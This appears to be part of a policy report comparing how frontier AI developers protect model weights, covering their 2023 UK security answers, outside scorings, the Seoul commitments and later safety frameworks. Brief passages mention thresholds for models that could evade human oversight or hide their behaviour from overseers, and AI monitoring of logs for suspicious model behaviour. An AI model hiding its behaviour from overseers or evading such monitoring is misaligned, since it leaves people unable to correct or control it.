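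| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Inflection | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and suppliers | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete | General | General | Concrete | Concrete |
| Assets | Concrete | General | Silent | Silent | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete |
| Awareness of threats | Concrete | Silent | Concrete | General | Silent | Concrete | Silent |
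| Incident response | Concrete | Silent | Concrete | Silent | Silent | Concrete | Silent |
| Monitoring | General | Silent | Concrete | Silent | Silent | Concrete | Silent |
| Secure use by customers | Concrete | Silent | Concrete | Concrete | Silent | General | Concrete |
| Combined security | Concrete | Silent | Silent | Silent | General | Concrete | Silent |
| Insider risk | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete | General | Concrete | Concrete | Silent |

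Some of these ratings are close calls. A company gets "concrete" for naming one relevant control, even if it ignored the rest of the practice. Under insider risk, for example, the catalogue asks for a board member responsible for protective security, but no security answer mentions one. Meta's two "concrete" ratings both rest on its promise to restrict access to unreleased weights. Companies also included some relevant material in their answers on other topics. Inflection explained in its answer on misuse that it monitored its users closely, and OpenAI briefly mentioned insider threats in its answer on research.

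Amazon and Microsoft each have seven "concrete" ratings out of eight, and Google DeepMind has six. OpenAI has three, Anthropic and Meta have two each, and Inflection has one. The differences are partly due to the catalogue's practices being so general that companies with large security departments could describe what those departments already did. The count is a poor measure of how well each company protected its weights.

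The recruited engineer, who can read the weights of an unreleased model and accepts money for a copy, is a more direct test. OpenAI's rule against distributing weights would not affect this person, nor would Meta's rule if the engineer's job required access. Microsoft's encryption would help only if the engineer could not obtain the decrypted file. Google DeepMind's insider threat team and Amazon's investigators might notice the copying, depending on what they watched. Anthropic's two-party control is the measure most clearly designed for this situation, because the engineer would need a colleague to approve access. But the colleague might approve a plausible request without much thought, and Anthropic was still introducing the system when it published the post.

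None of the seven companies said in its security answer how many people could read the weights, or whether anything limited how much data could leave the place where they were stored. None identified the strongest attacker it expected to stop. Several described general preparations for security incidents, but none explained what it would do if it discovered that someone had copied its weights.

### Scores and rankings

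Outside researchers judged the answers within days. The more systematic assessment came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues divided the UK catalogue into 42 practices and compared six companies' answers, all but Inflection's, with the full list.

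Fifteen reviewers, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and the security of language models, scored the companies' policies. They gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might have met, and none for the rest. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The maximum was 84 points, and the reviewers converted each total into a percentage and a grade from A to F.

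The commentary from MIRI, published on 31 October, was less formal. Nate Soares wrote most of it after skimming the policies and filling in gaps from what he already knew about the companies. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, added a second opinion. The commentary also left out Inflection. The table shows the Leverhulme scores beside what each group wrote specifically about security.

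| Company | Leverhulme score | Leverhulme reviewers on security | Gray on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% (B) | No specific comment | "Aspirational" |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (C) | No specific comment | Takes it seriously |
| Microsoft | 75% (C) | Excellent, but could show more commitment to securing weights | Focused on short-term security risks |
| OpenAI | 74% (C) | Slightly less good than other laboratories | Decent |
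| Amazon | 58% (E) | Particularly strong on data centres | Takes it seriously |
| Meta | 48% (F) | One of two areas where it lost most points | No specific comment |

The overall scores are a poor guide to weight security. If the reviewers counted the catalogue's eight security practices separately, these made up only 16 of the 84 points. In that case, a company could have scored zero on security and still received 81 per cent overall, one percentage point below Anthropic. Amazon came fifth out of six even though the reviewers singled out its physical security for praise. It lost points mainly on reporting and information sharing. Small differences in score also mean little. Microsoft and OpenAI were one point apart, which is the difference between meeting a practice and perhaps meeting it.

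Anthropic's score is hard to explain from its security answer alone. It scored 82 per cent, losing about 15 points, mainly on controls over training data according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Yet its security page and blog post do not mention five of the eight practices, which would have lost it ten points. The reviewers probably gave it credit for material elsewhere, such as its scaling policy, or read the post more generously. They also said that Anthropic's answers were harder to analyse because they were spread over several web pages.

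The reviewers linked Meta's low marks on security and misuse to the debate about open release. According to the catalogue, developers who published weights gave up many ways of preventing misuse, so Meta was bound to do badly on a list written mostly on the assumption that developers would keep control of their models. But Meta could have described how it protected weights before release in as much detail as Amazon described its data centres, so this doesn't make its low security mark unfair.

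Soares used a much stricter standard than the Leverhulme reviewers. They had asked whether the policies matched the government's list, while he asked whether the policies were adequate to the danger of AI smarter than humans, and he would have given all six an F. He ranked Anthropic's first, closely followed by OpenAI's, then Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's, Amazon's and Meta's. Gray instead rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's about equal, Google DeepMind's far better than Microsoft's, and Amazon's only modestly worse than Microsoft's. Soares had ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind in an earlier draft, but Gray persuaded him to put Google DeepMind a little higher.

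Gray observed that the policies dealt with two problems that need different skills. One was security, such as making it difficult for outsiders to steal weights. The other was safe deployment, which means not releasing a model that goes out of control or helps a customer do something catastrophic. In the MIRI commentary, Gray found OpenAI and Anthropic the most serious about safe deployment but doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. Anthropic could cite only its advocacy of stronger controls, while the older technology companies had decades of experience.

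This reading fits the companies' answers well, except for Meta, an established company that gave a thin answer on security. It also explains why Anthropic could lead both overall rankings with so little to report on security. But Gray was judging Amazon partly by its reputation, and admitted not knowing the security standards of the teams that developed its AI. A company can protect its customers' data very well and still give its own researchers easy access to weights, because researchers need to work quickly and often want to copy and modify models. The cloud companies' answers don't show whether their AI teams followed the same rules as the rest of the company.

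In a comment on 1 November, reproduced with a copy of the MIRI post, Gray wrote that Inflection said the right things in its few sentences on security. Gray was more worried by the company's plan to build AI companions that understood human psychology.

Both assessments were done quickly and have some flaws as a result. For example, Gray criticised Microsoft for never mentioning biological risks, but Microsoft had written that outside experts would test new and highly capable models for dangerous capabilities related to biosecurity. The Leverhulme reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of it. They also published their scoring spreadsheet so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

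### What a company's own account can show

A written answer is most useful when it is specific enough for evidence to contradict it. OpenAI stated that only Microsoft received its most powerful weights, which would be false if any other partner held a copy. Inflection's claim of a "high level of security" is almost impossible to contradict, because even after a leak the company could argue that the level had been high.

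Specific answers also let readers separate current practice from plans. Amazon described most of its controls in the present tense. Anthropic was still introducing its main controls, Google DeepMind was strengthening its protection against exfiltration, and Meta wrote that it "will have in place" its insider threat programme. These companies were open about the state of their work, and the UK government had not asked for completion dates. But a reader who counted every control mentioned as already in place would have overestimated the protection that existed in October 2023.

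Omissions are harder to interpret. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought Microsoft could show more commitment to securing weights through multi-party authorisation, which Anthropic recommended. But Anthropic wrote that major technology companies already used this method widely, so Microsoft may have had it and not thought to mention it. Anthropic did mention it, but was still putting it in place. Scoring the text gives companies credit for the controls they describe, whether or not they have them. The title of the Leverhulme review overstates what its method could show, because the reviewers compared the policies with the government's list and could not observe whether the companies met it in practice.

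Gray saw the same difficulty in the bug bounties. One company offered up to $15,000 and another up to $20,000, and Gray asked whether the difference mattered and whether companies that gave no figure paid more or less. The first figure matches Microsoft's new bounty for AI products, and the second matches OpenAI's general bounty. But Microsoft also paid up to $100,000 for flaws in its cloud products, and someone looking for a route to stored weights might well find one of those flaws. Comparing the companies' figures can therefore mislead if their bounties cover different things.

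A company can also describe its security accurately and still have a serious failure. Linwei Ding uploaded documents from Google for eleven months, ending in about April 2023. Six months later, Google DeepMind described Google's dedicated insider threat team to the UK government. The description may have been entirely true, because the team could work around the clock and still miss an employee copying documents. No one could have learned about such a failure from the company's answer.

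In MIRI's commentary, Soares proposed that independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company imposed on the public, so that nobody had to rely on a company's assurance that it was being careful enough. Gray added that a meaningful evaluation would have to look at companies' track records and other statements. A track record is only partly informative about weight security, because a skilled thief may leave no sign and a company has little reason to announce a theft that nobody else has noticed.

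Companies have a reasonable excuse for leaving things out. Inflection wrote that it could not disclose all its measures "for security reasons". An attacker would benefit from knowing which staff could read the weights, what monitoring software a company used, or how much outgoing data would set off an alarm. A complete list of defences also reveals which ones are missing. If the UK government had insisted on a full answer under each of its eight practices, the published answers would have shown attackers where all seven companies were weak.

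But secrecy doesn't justify all of the gaps. A two-person rule still works when the attacker knows about it, because the attacker has to recruit or deceive a second person. Publishing the number of people with access to the weights or the date of the last outside test would give away little. The case for naming the strongest attacker a company expected to stop is weaker, because that might encourage stronger attackers, although a capable intelligence service could probably make its own estimate. Inflection claimed that its undisclosed measures were "competitive with the best standards in the field". It could not easily have known this, because its rivals kept some of their measures secret too.

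Companies can also show sensitive details to people they trust without publishing them. OpenAI's customers could see its audit reports, and Amazon wrote that several independent assessors had validated its security controls. The UK catalogue suggested that developers tell security agencies directly how they protected their models. The UK government published the answers to encourage transparency and help companies share good practice, and a general description was often enough for those purposes. The government would have needed someone with access to a company's systems to check whether that company could stop a particular kind of thief.

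## What did the Seoul commitments promise on security?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In October 2023, before the previous summit, companies had described their security separately, in varying form and length, but the commitments are a single shared text. The text is voluntary, runs to about a thousand words, and mentions model weights twice.

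### How the text is built

The signatories promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the following summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly, according to the copy of the commitments in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

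Next comes a list of eight "current best practices", which the companies say they will implement. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped into three outcomes.

Under Outcome 1, which covers risk management, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models (paragraph I) and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced (II). They also promise to explain how they intend to keep risks within those thresholds (III), decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one (IV), and keep improving their ability to do all this (V). Under Outcome 2, they agree to assign roles and sufficient resources to the work (VI). Under Outcome 3, they promise to be open about what they are doing (VII) and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking it (VIII).

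Model weights first appear in the third of the eight best practices, where the companies agree to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

The other mention is in paragraph III, where the companies promise to "articulate how" they will choose and carry out measures to reduce risk, such as changing how a system behaves and "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Strictly speaking, the companies promised an explanation, and weight security is an example of what it might cover. A company could hardly write a credible framework without mentioning security, but the paragraph does not set a minimum level of security.

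Paragraph VII also affects security, though without mentioning it. Companies need not publish information if doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed to this as a limit on the promise of transparency. Details of how a company guards its weights are an obvious case for the exception, and Inflection had already withheld details of some of its measures on similar grounds. The signatories agreed that they should still share such details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". That would let someone outside the company examine its defences without revealing them to attackers, but the company decides when sharing is appropriate.

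### Reading the pledge closely

"Invest" describes an effort, not a result. A company keeps the promise by putting money or staff into safeguards, and the signatories did not say how much, or which attackers the safeguards should stop. A developer that buys software to monitor its staff has invested, even if an engineer bribed by outsiders then copies the weights. The companies introduced the whole list with a stronger verb, "implement", but the practice they agreed to implement here is investing.

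The pledge does name insiders, but it names no particular safeguard against them.

"Unreleased" excludes weights that a company has published, so developers of open-weight models could sign without changing what they publish, and some did. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the chief executive of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models". Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, mentioned the company's latest open model, Llama 3, on the same occasion.

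The pledge still applies to these companies because any model is unreleased until its weights are published, and a company may decide never to publish its most capable one. The pledge doesn't help a signatory decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. The promises about thresholds are the relevant ones for that decision, since publishing weights is a way of deploying a model.

The Seoul pledge covers model weights but not the methods or data used to produce them. The G7's earlier voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also covers algorithms, servers and datasets. Under that code, developers should "invest in and implement" security controls, which is a stronger commitment than the Seoul pledge to "invest" alone.

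### What changed between July 2023 and May 2024

Seoul's eight best practices are the eight headings of the July 2023 White House commitments, in the same order and with small changes, though the heading on weights is identical. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) reproduces the full American text, which has a paragraph of explanation under each heading. The paragraph on weights, which has no equivalent in the Seoul text, commits the companies to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a "robust insider threat detection program", and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment.

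Outsiders could check companies against those details. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the July promises into a set of tests. One was whether a company had security controls specifically for weights, beyond general good practice in cloud security. Another was whether it restricted access to the weights themselves, as opposed to its code or data. Both tests quote the explanatory paragraph, and Seoul's wording alone would provide little basis for them.

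The Seoul pledge covers a wider range of models than the White House promise on weights. The White House promise applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so read literally it did not cover GPT-4's own weights. The Seoul commitments apply to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

The table sets the two pledges beside the UK catalogue.

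| | White House, July 2023 | UK catalogue, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Promise by seven companies | Government's menu of options | Promise by sixteen companies |
| Protection of weights | Invest in safeguards, and treat weights as core intellectual property | Identify weights as an asset and protect them in proportion | Invest in safeguards, and explain security controls in a framework |
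| Insiders | Job-based access and a detection programme | Screening, training, continuing review and board responsibility | "Insider threat safeguards", with no detail |
| Buildings | A secure environment for the weights | Physical security as part of a joint risk assessment | Nothing specific |
| Suppliers | Nothing specific | Regular checks, to the developer's own standards | Nothing specific |
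| Security incidents | General information sharing | A response plan, and reports to the authorities | General information sharing |
| Stronger security for more dangerous models | Nothing specific | Suggested, with thresholds | Promised, with thresholds that each company sets |
| If safeguards fall short | Nothing specific | Prepare to pause | Do not develop or deploy |
| Published policy | Reports on major new models | Summaries, if the developer chooses | A safety framework before the French summit |

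The catalogue's chapter on capability scaling already included, as suggestions, much of what looks new in the Seoul column. In Seoul, companies promised to follow these suggestions and accepted a deadline for publishing their plans.

The Seoul commitments left out most of the catalogue's practical advice on security. A company could meet them as written without screening contractors, inspecting its suppliers or making a board member responsible for security. Leaving this out was arguably reasonable in a short text meant for companies on three continents, because each could put the details in its own framework. The signatories also promised in paragraph V to take account of "emerging best practice" and international standards, but they did not mention the catalogue, so their frameworks did not have to follow its list.

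The omission of incident reporting is harder to defend, because warning others may be the most useful thing a developer can still do after a theft. The UK government had suggested that developers report any compromise of their systems to the authorities. The companies in Seoul agreed only "to work toward information sharing", without saying what information or with whom, so a signatory that discovered a theft and told nobody could argue that it had kept the commitment.

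### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Paragraph IV contains the firmest promise in the text. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

This could make weak security a reason to give up a model. For example, a company might decide that giving a terrorist group substantial help in making a biological weapon would be intolerable, then find in testing that a new model could do so. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and watches its customers for misuse, and both measures work well while the model stays on the company's servers. But a criminal gang could probably steal the weights and train the refusals away. If the company counts theft among the risks, the remaining risk is still above its threshold, so it must either improve its security or give up the model.

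The Seoul text comes closer to stating this rule than the UK catalogue did, but a company can still avoid the rule without openly breaking it. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. It could also leave theft out of that judgment. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which ought to include misuse by a thief, but the paragraph does not mention theft.

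The timing of risk assessments is another weakness. The companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". A company might therefore discover that a model is dangerous only after training it, when the weights are already on its servers and worth stealing.

The word "develop" matters more to weight security than "deploy", because a model that a company never releases can still be stolen. When the summit closed, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' task as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That is a narrower promise than the one the companies signed, and it would not cover the theft of a model the developer had decided not to release.

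The commitments let each company define its own thresholds, in terms of model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The text adds only that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* wrote of "specific agreed-upon thresholds", which gave the impression that all companies would share them. Separately, on 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the French summit. They named help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as possible severe risks.

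OpenAI, one of the signatories, was more specific about attackers than the common text. In a statement on the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would need to strengthen its security to become "ultimately" resilient to "sophisticated state actor attacks", which implies that it did not think it was resilient to them yet. The company was also exploring confidential computing for the chips that run its models. Unlike ordinary encryption, this technique keeps data protected inside the hardware while a program is using it.

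### Who signed

All seven companies that had answered the UK government in 2023 signed in Seoul, with Google signing for Google DeepMind. The other nine signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from Abu Dhabi, and Naver and Samsung are South Korean. Their signatures gave the pledge a wider reach than the earlier American and British exercises. Security at a few American companies would not be enough if others caught up with them, because thieves could then target the developer with the weakest security.

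Four more companies joined later. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as the American chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. That brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was not on the list.

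The four companies that joined late appeared on the list three days before the Paris summit opened, and that summit was the deadline for companies to publish their frameworks. The text makes no separate provision for companies that join late. Unless the four had already been working on their frameworks for some time, they accepted a deadline they were likely to miss.

In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published, national leaders recognised the particular responsibility of frontier developers and noted the companies' commitments, but did not endorse the individual promises or offer to enforce them. China's government took part in the summit's discussions but did not sign the ministers' parallel statement of 22 May, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had joined the companies' pledge on severe risks.

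### From Bletchley to Seoul

The UK government wrote that the Seoul commitments built on agreements made with companies at Bletchley Park, the American commitments and the Hiroshima code, but it did not mention its own catalogue of frontier safety processes.

The American source is the easiest to confirm, because eight headings match in the same order, which can hardly be a coincidence, and the security heading is identical. The link to the Hiroshima code is plausible but weaker. "Robust security controls" appears in both the code and paragraph III, but the phrase is ordinary enough that two groups of officials could easily have chosen it independently.

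The Seoul commitments' wording on model weights probably didn't come from the Bletchley agreements. At the session with companies on 2 November 2023, governments and developers discussed testing models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (2023), the outcome published by the UK government, doesn't mention weights.

The thresholds have several possible origins. They closely resemble the catalogue's chapter on capability scaling, which the same government had published seven months earlier. But some companies already worked this way. Anthropic had published its scaling policy before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of 2023. The day before the Seoul announcement, Lue (2024) wrote in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* that Google DeepMind had recently introduced its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments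 as a way to spread practices like the Preparedness Framework.

The catalogue had drawn on what companies were doing, so the influence may have gone both ways. The public documents show a set of ideas moving between governments and a few developers over ten months, but not who proposed the thresholds for Seoul or why the drafters kept the short American heading on weights and dropped the explanation beneath it.

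### First reactions

The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called it a "world first" for so many leading companies from different parts of the world to agree to the same safety commitments. The UK government published this alongside about two dozen other statements, nearly all from officials, signatories and sympathetic experts. None of them mentioned model weights. The speakers mainly discussed the thresholds, the promise to stop, and the range of countries involved.

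Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but thought it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, saw the pledge as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

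Jamie Moles, a technical manager at the security company ExtraHop, told Infosecurity Magazine that the Seoul agreement felt like "a classic case of empty promises". Moles objected to its vague principles and wanted companies to talk to cyber security experts instead of making grand pronouncements. One of the principles Moles listed, "ethical", isn't in the Seoul text, and the promise to stop is more definite than the criticism suggests. The criticism is fair on security, because "robust" has no fixed meaning. The companies could have given it one by naming the kind of attacker they would defend against or a few specific controls.

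A Guardian report, *First companies sign up to AI safety standards*, relayed criticism that the standards were "lacking teeth" because companies had agreed only to work towards sharing information, invest in cyber security and prioritise research. All three examples come from the list of best practices, the weakest part of the text. A fairer description would have included the promises on thresholds, although the companies face no penalty for breaking those either.

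There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but that three had yet to do so, according to a late April 2024 Politico report. The magazine asked the UK technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying instead that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and set a precedent for global standards.

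Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in technology and society at the University of Toronto, gave a better defence of the loose wording, valuing its flexibility in a fast-changing field. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular security controls in an international text but, as with the UK catalogue, it doesn't explain why the text names no attacker to defend against.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the pledge might be the best possible short of every company adopting a specific policy, because each company would now have to write down its thresholds and safeguards. But the commitments did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether the safeguards were sufficient, both of which the post called "absolutely crucial". The post added that people had paid little attention to what the existing policies contained, so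 a company might publish a basically meaningless one without anyone noticing.

The author also regretted that the text did not cover models that companies use only internally. This matters for weight security because an internal model may be more capable than any model on sale and is just as easy to copy. The UK catalogue had suggested that some models might need security controls before a developer's own staff used them. The Seoul signatories could read "deploy" as including internal use, but they had not said they would.

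Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, observed that speakers at the Paris summit emphasised the benefits of AI more than its risks, which raised questions about the future of the Seoul goals. Wilhelm also saw signs of a growing consensus on standards, because a separate set of Chinese AI safety commitments reflected the Seoul text.

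## How did the signatories turn the pledge into security requirements?

Under most of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, and the results determine how closely it must guard the weights. But the companies plan for different thieves, and some have left themselves much more room than others to carry on when their security falls short.

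### How a test result leads to a security requirement

The company first chooses the abilities that would make a model dangerous. The most common choices are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company then sets a capability threshold for each ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, Google DeepMind traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need.

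The company then tests its models against the thresholds. A test can understate what a model can do, because people may later find better ways of using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore treats each test result as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities. OpenAI has also acted as if a model had crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. Google DeepMind sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to warn it if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

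A model that crosses a threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, are meant to prevent misuse through the company's own service, while security safeguards are meant to prevent theft of the weights. Companies describe the security they need in different ways. Google DeepMind recommends a level based on RAND's scale, Anthropic has described the attackers it wants to stop, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards".

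The last step is to decide what happens if the safeguards are not ready. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks it compared set conditions for stopping a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for stopping its development. As with the Seoul promise, stopping development matters more for weight security than stopping deployment.

Each company judges for itself whether it has met its requirements. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

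The mechanism has the same timing problem as the Seoul text, since a company can't test a model until its weights exist. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company, which could be long after training. Google DeepMind (2025) says its standard approach includes applying some security measures before a model reaches a threshold, which reduces this problem. But it applies them only "where appropriate", and a model could be more capable than the company expected.

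### Anthropic: from required safeguards to public goals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The May 2025 edition has two ASL-3 standards, one for deploying a model and one for securing its weights. Anthropic activated both for the first time that month, when it released Claude Opus 4.

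The measures Anthropic reported at the time included two-party authorisation for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic was still introducing two-party authorisation in 2023. The limits on outgoing data help because the weights file is so large. At ten megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than a day to transfer, which would give the company time to notice and cut the connection.

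Both measures would hinder the recruited engineer who accepts money for a copy of the weights. Yet on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating the standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its policy required it to stop. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders, including any employee skilled enough to get round the controls. It still covered ordinary employees who tried to copy the weights.

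Anthropic said the danger from a model at this threshold came from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. It added that few of its employees would be capable of stealing the model. The comparison with jailbreaks is a reason to worry less about theft by anyone, so it doesn't explain why insiders should be the exception. The point about employees does concern insiders, but one successful thief would be enough. That person could publish the weights, giving large numbers of people the unrestricted access Anthropic was worried about, and Anthropic could not fix this as it could a jailbreak.

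Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this the policy's most significant update. The old policy set out the security required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause rather than train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this division.

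The gap between Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans is widest for the most dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly in line with SL4, RAND's level for stopping leading cyber-capable institutions. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans protection "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying ways someone could make such a weapon and to share policy ideas with governments.

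Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research. At that point, it thinks the industry should also be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive. Its own plan includes "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, though these projects won't protect models until they succeed. Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive logs of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

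Anthropic separated the two lists because, it argues, the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. This is a better argument against pausing than against strong security. A company can improve its security without its rivals' cooperation, and the theft of its most advanced model could still do harm even if those rivals were careless. But SL4 is expensive and slow to reach, so requiring it before further development could mean a long pause.

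Anthropic retained a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it would delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic would match those measures before continuing. Neither commitment applies to a model whose only dangerous ability is helping with weapons.

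The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures and how effective they are. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes in later editions, but may withhold details that could help attackers. Readers now learn more about the company's current practice than they did under the old policy, but have fewer requirements fixed in advance to compare it with.

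### Google DeepMind: a security level for each threshold

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. It has since published three more versions, and the latest it lists is 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Of the leading developers' frameworks, Google DeepMind's most clearly links a model's capabilities to the protection the company should give it.

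| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with severe harm | Level 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people who would benefit most are unlikely to be strong thieves |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks, with severe harm | Level 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences could adapt, and more security would slow innovation |
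| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ | The harm would be slower, and society could defend itself in other ways |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | Level 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Level 4 | A thief could reach far more dangerous capabilities in a short time |

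The whole numbers correspond to RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals for each level but not the specific measures RAND listed, noting that RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. This lets the company update its methods, but outsiders can't use RAND's list to check whether the company has reached a level.

Google DeepMind added its own "Level 2+", which builds on RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The extra measures "may include" dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and tests that imitate advanced attackers. At level 3, they may also prevent anyone from gaining access alone. Level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes 2+ as a stronger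 standard but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and another covers models that might be able to hide their behaviour from human overseers. Neither has a numbered security level, so the company only needs to judge that its security is adequate.

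Even for the main thresholds, Google DeepMind can continue with a model that has less than the recommended security. It can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception makes some sense when a thief could easily get an equally capable model elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak security to justify its own. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related problem, which is that its recommendations will have limited benefit unless the whole field adopts them.

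Google DeepMind lists the British catalogue, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, first among the sources that informed its framework, but doesn't explain what it took from the catalogue. The catalogue's chapter on capability scaling includes the basic idea of setting safeguards for different levels of capability, while the framework's numbered security levels come from RAND.

### OpenAI: the model as a possible intruder

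OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. According to the passages METR quotes, a High model needs robust safeguards before deployment and "appropriate security controls" during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

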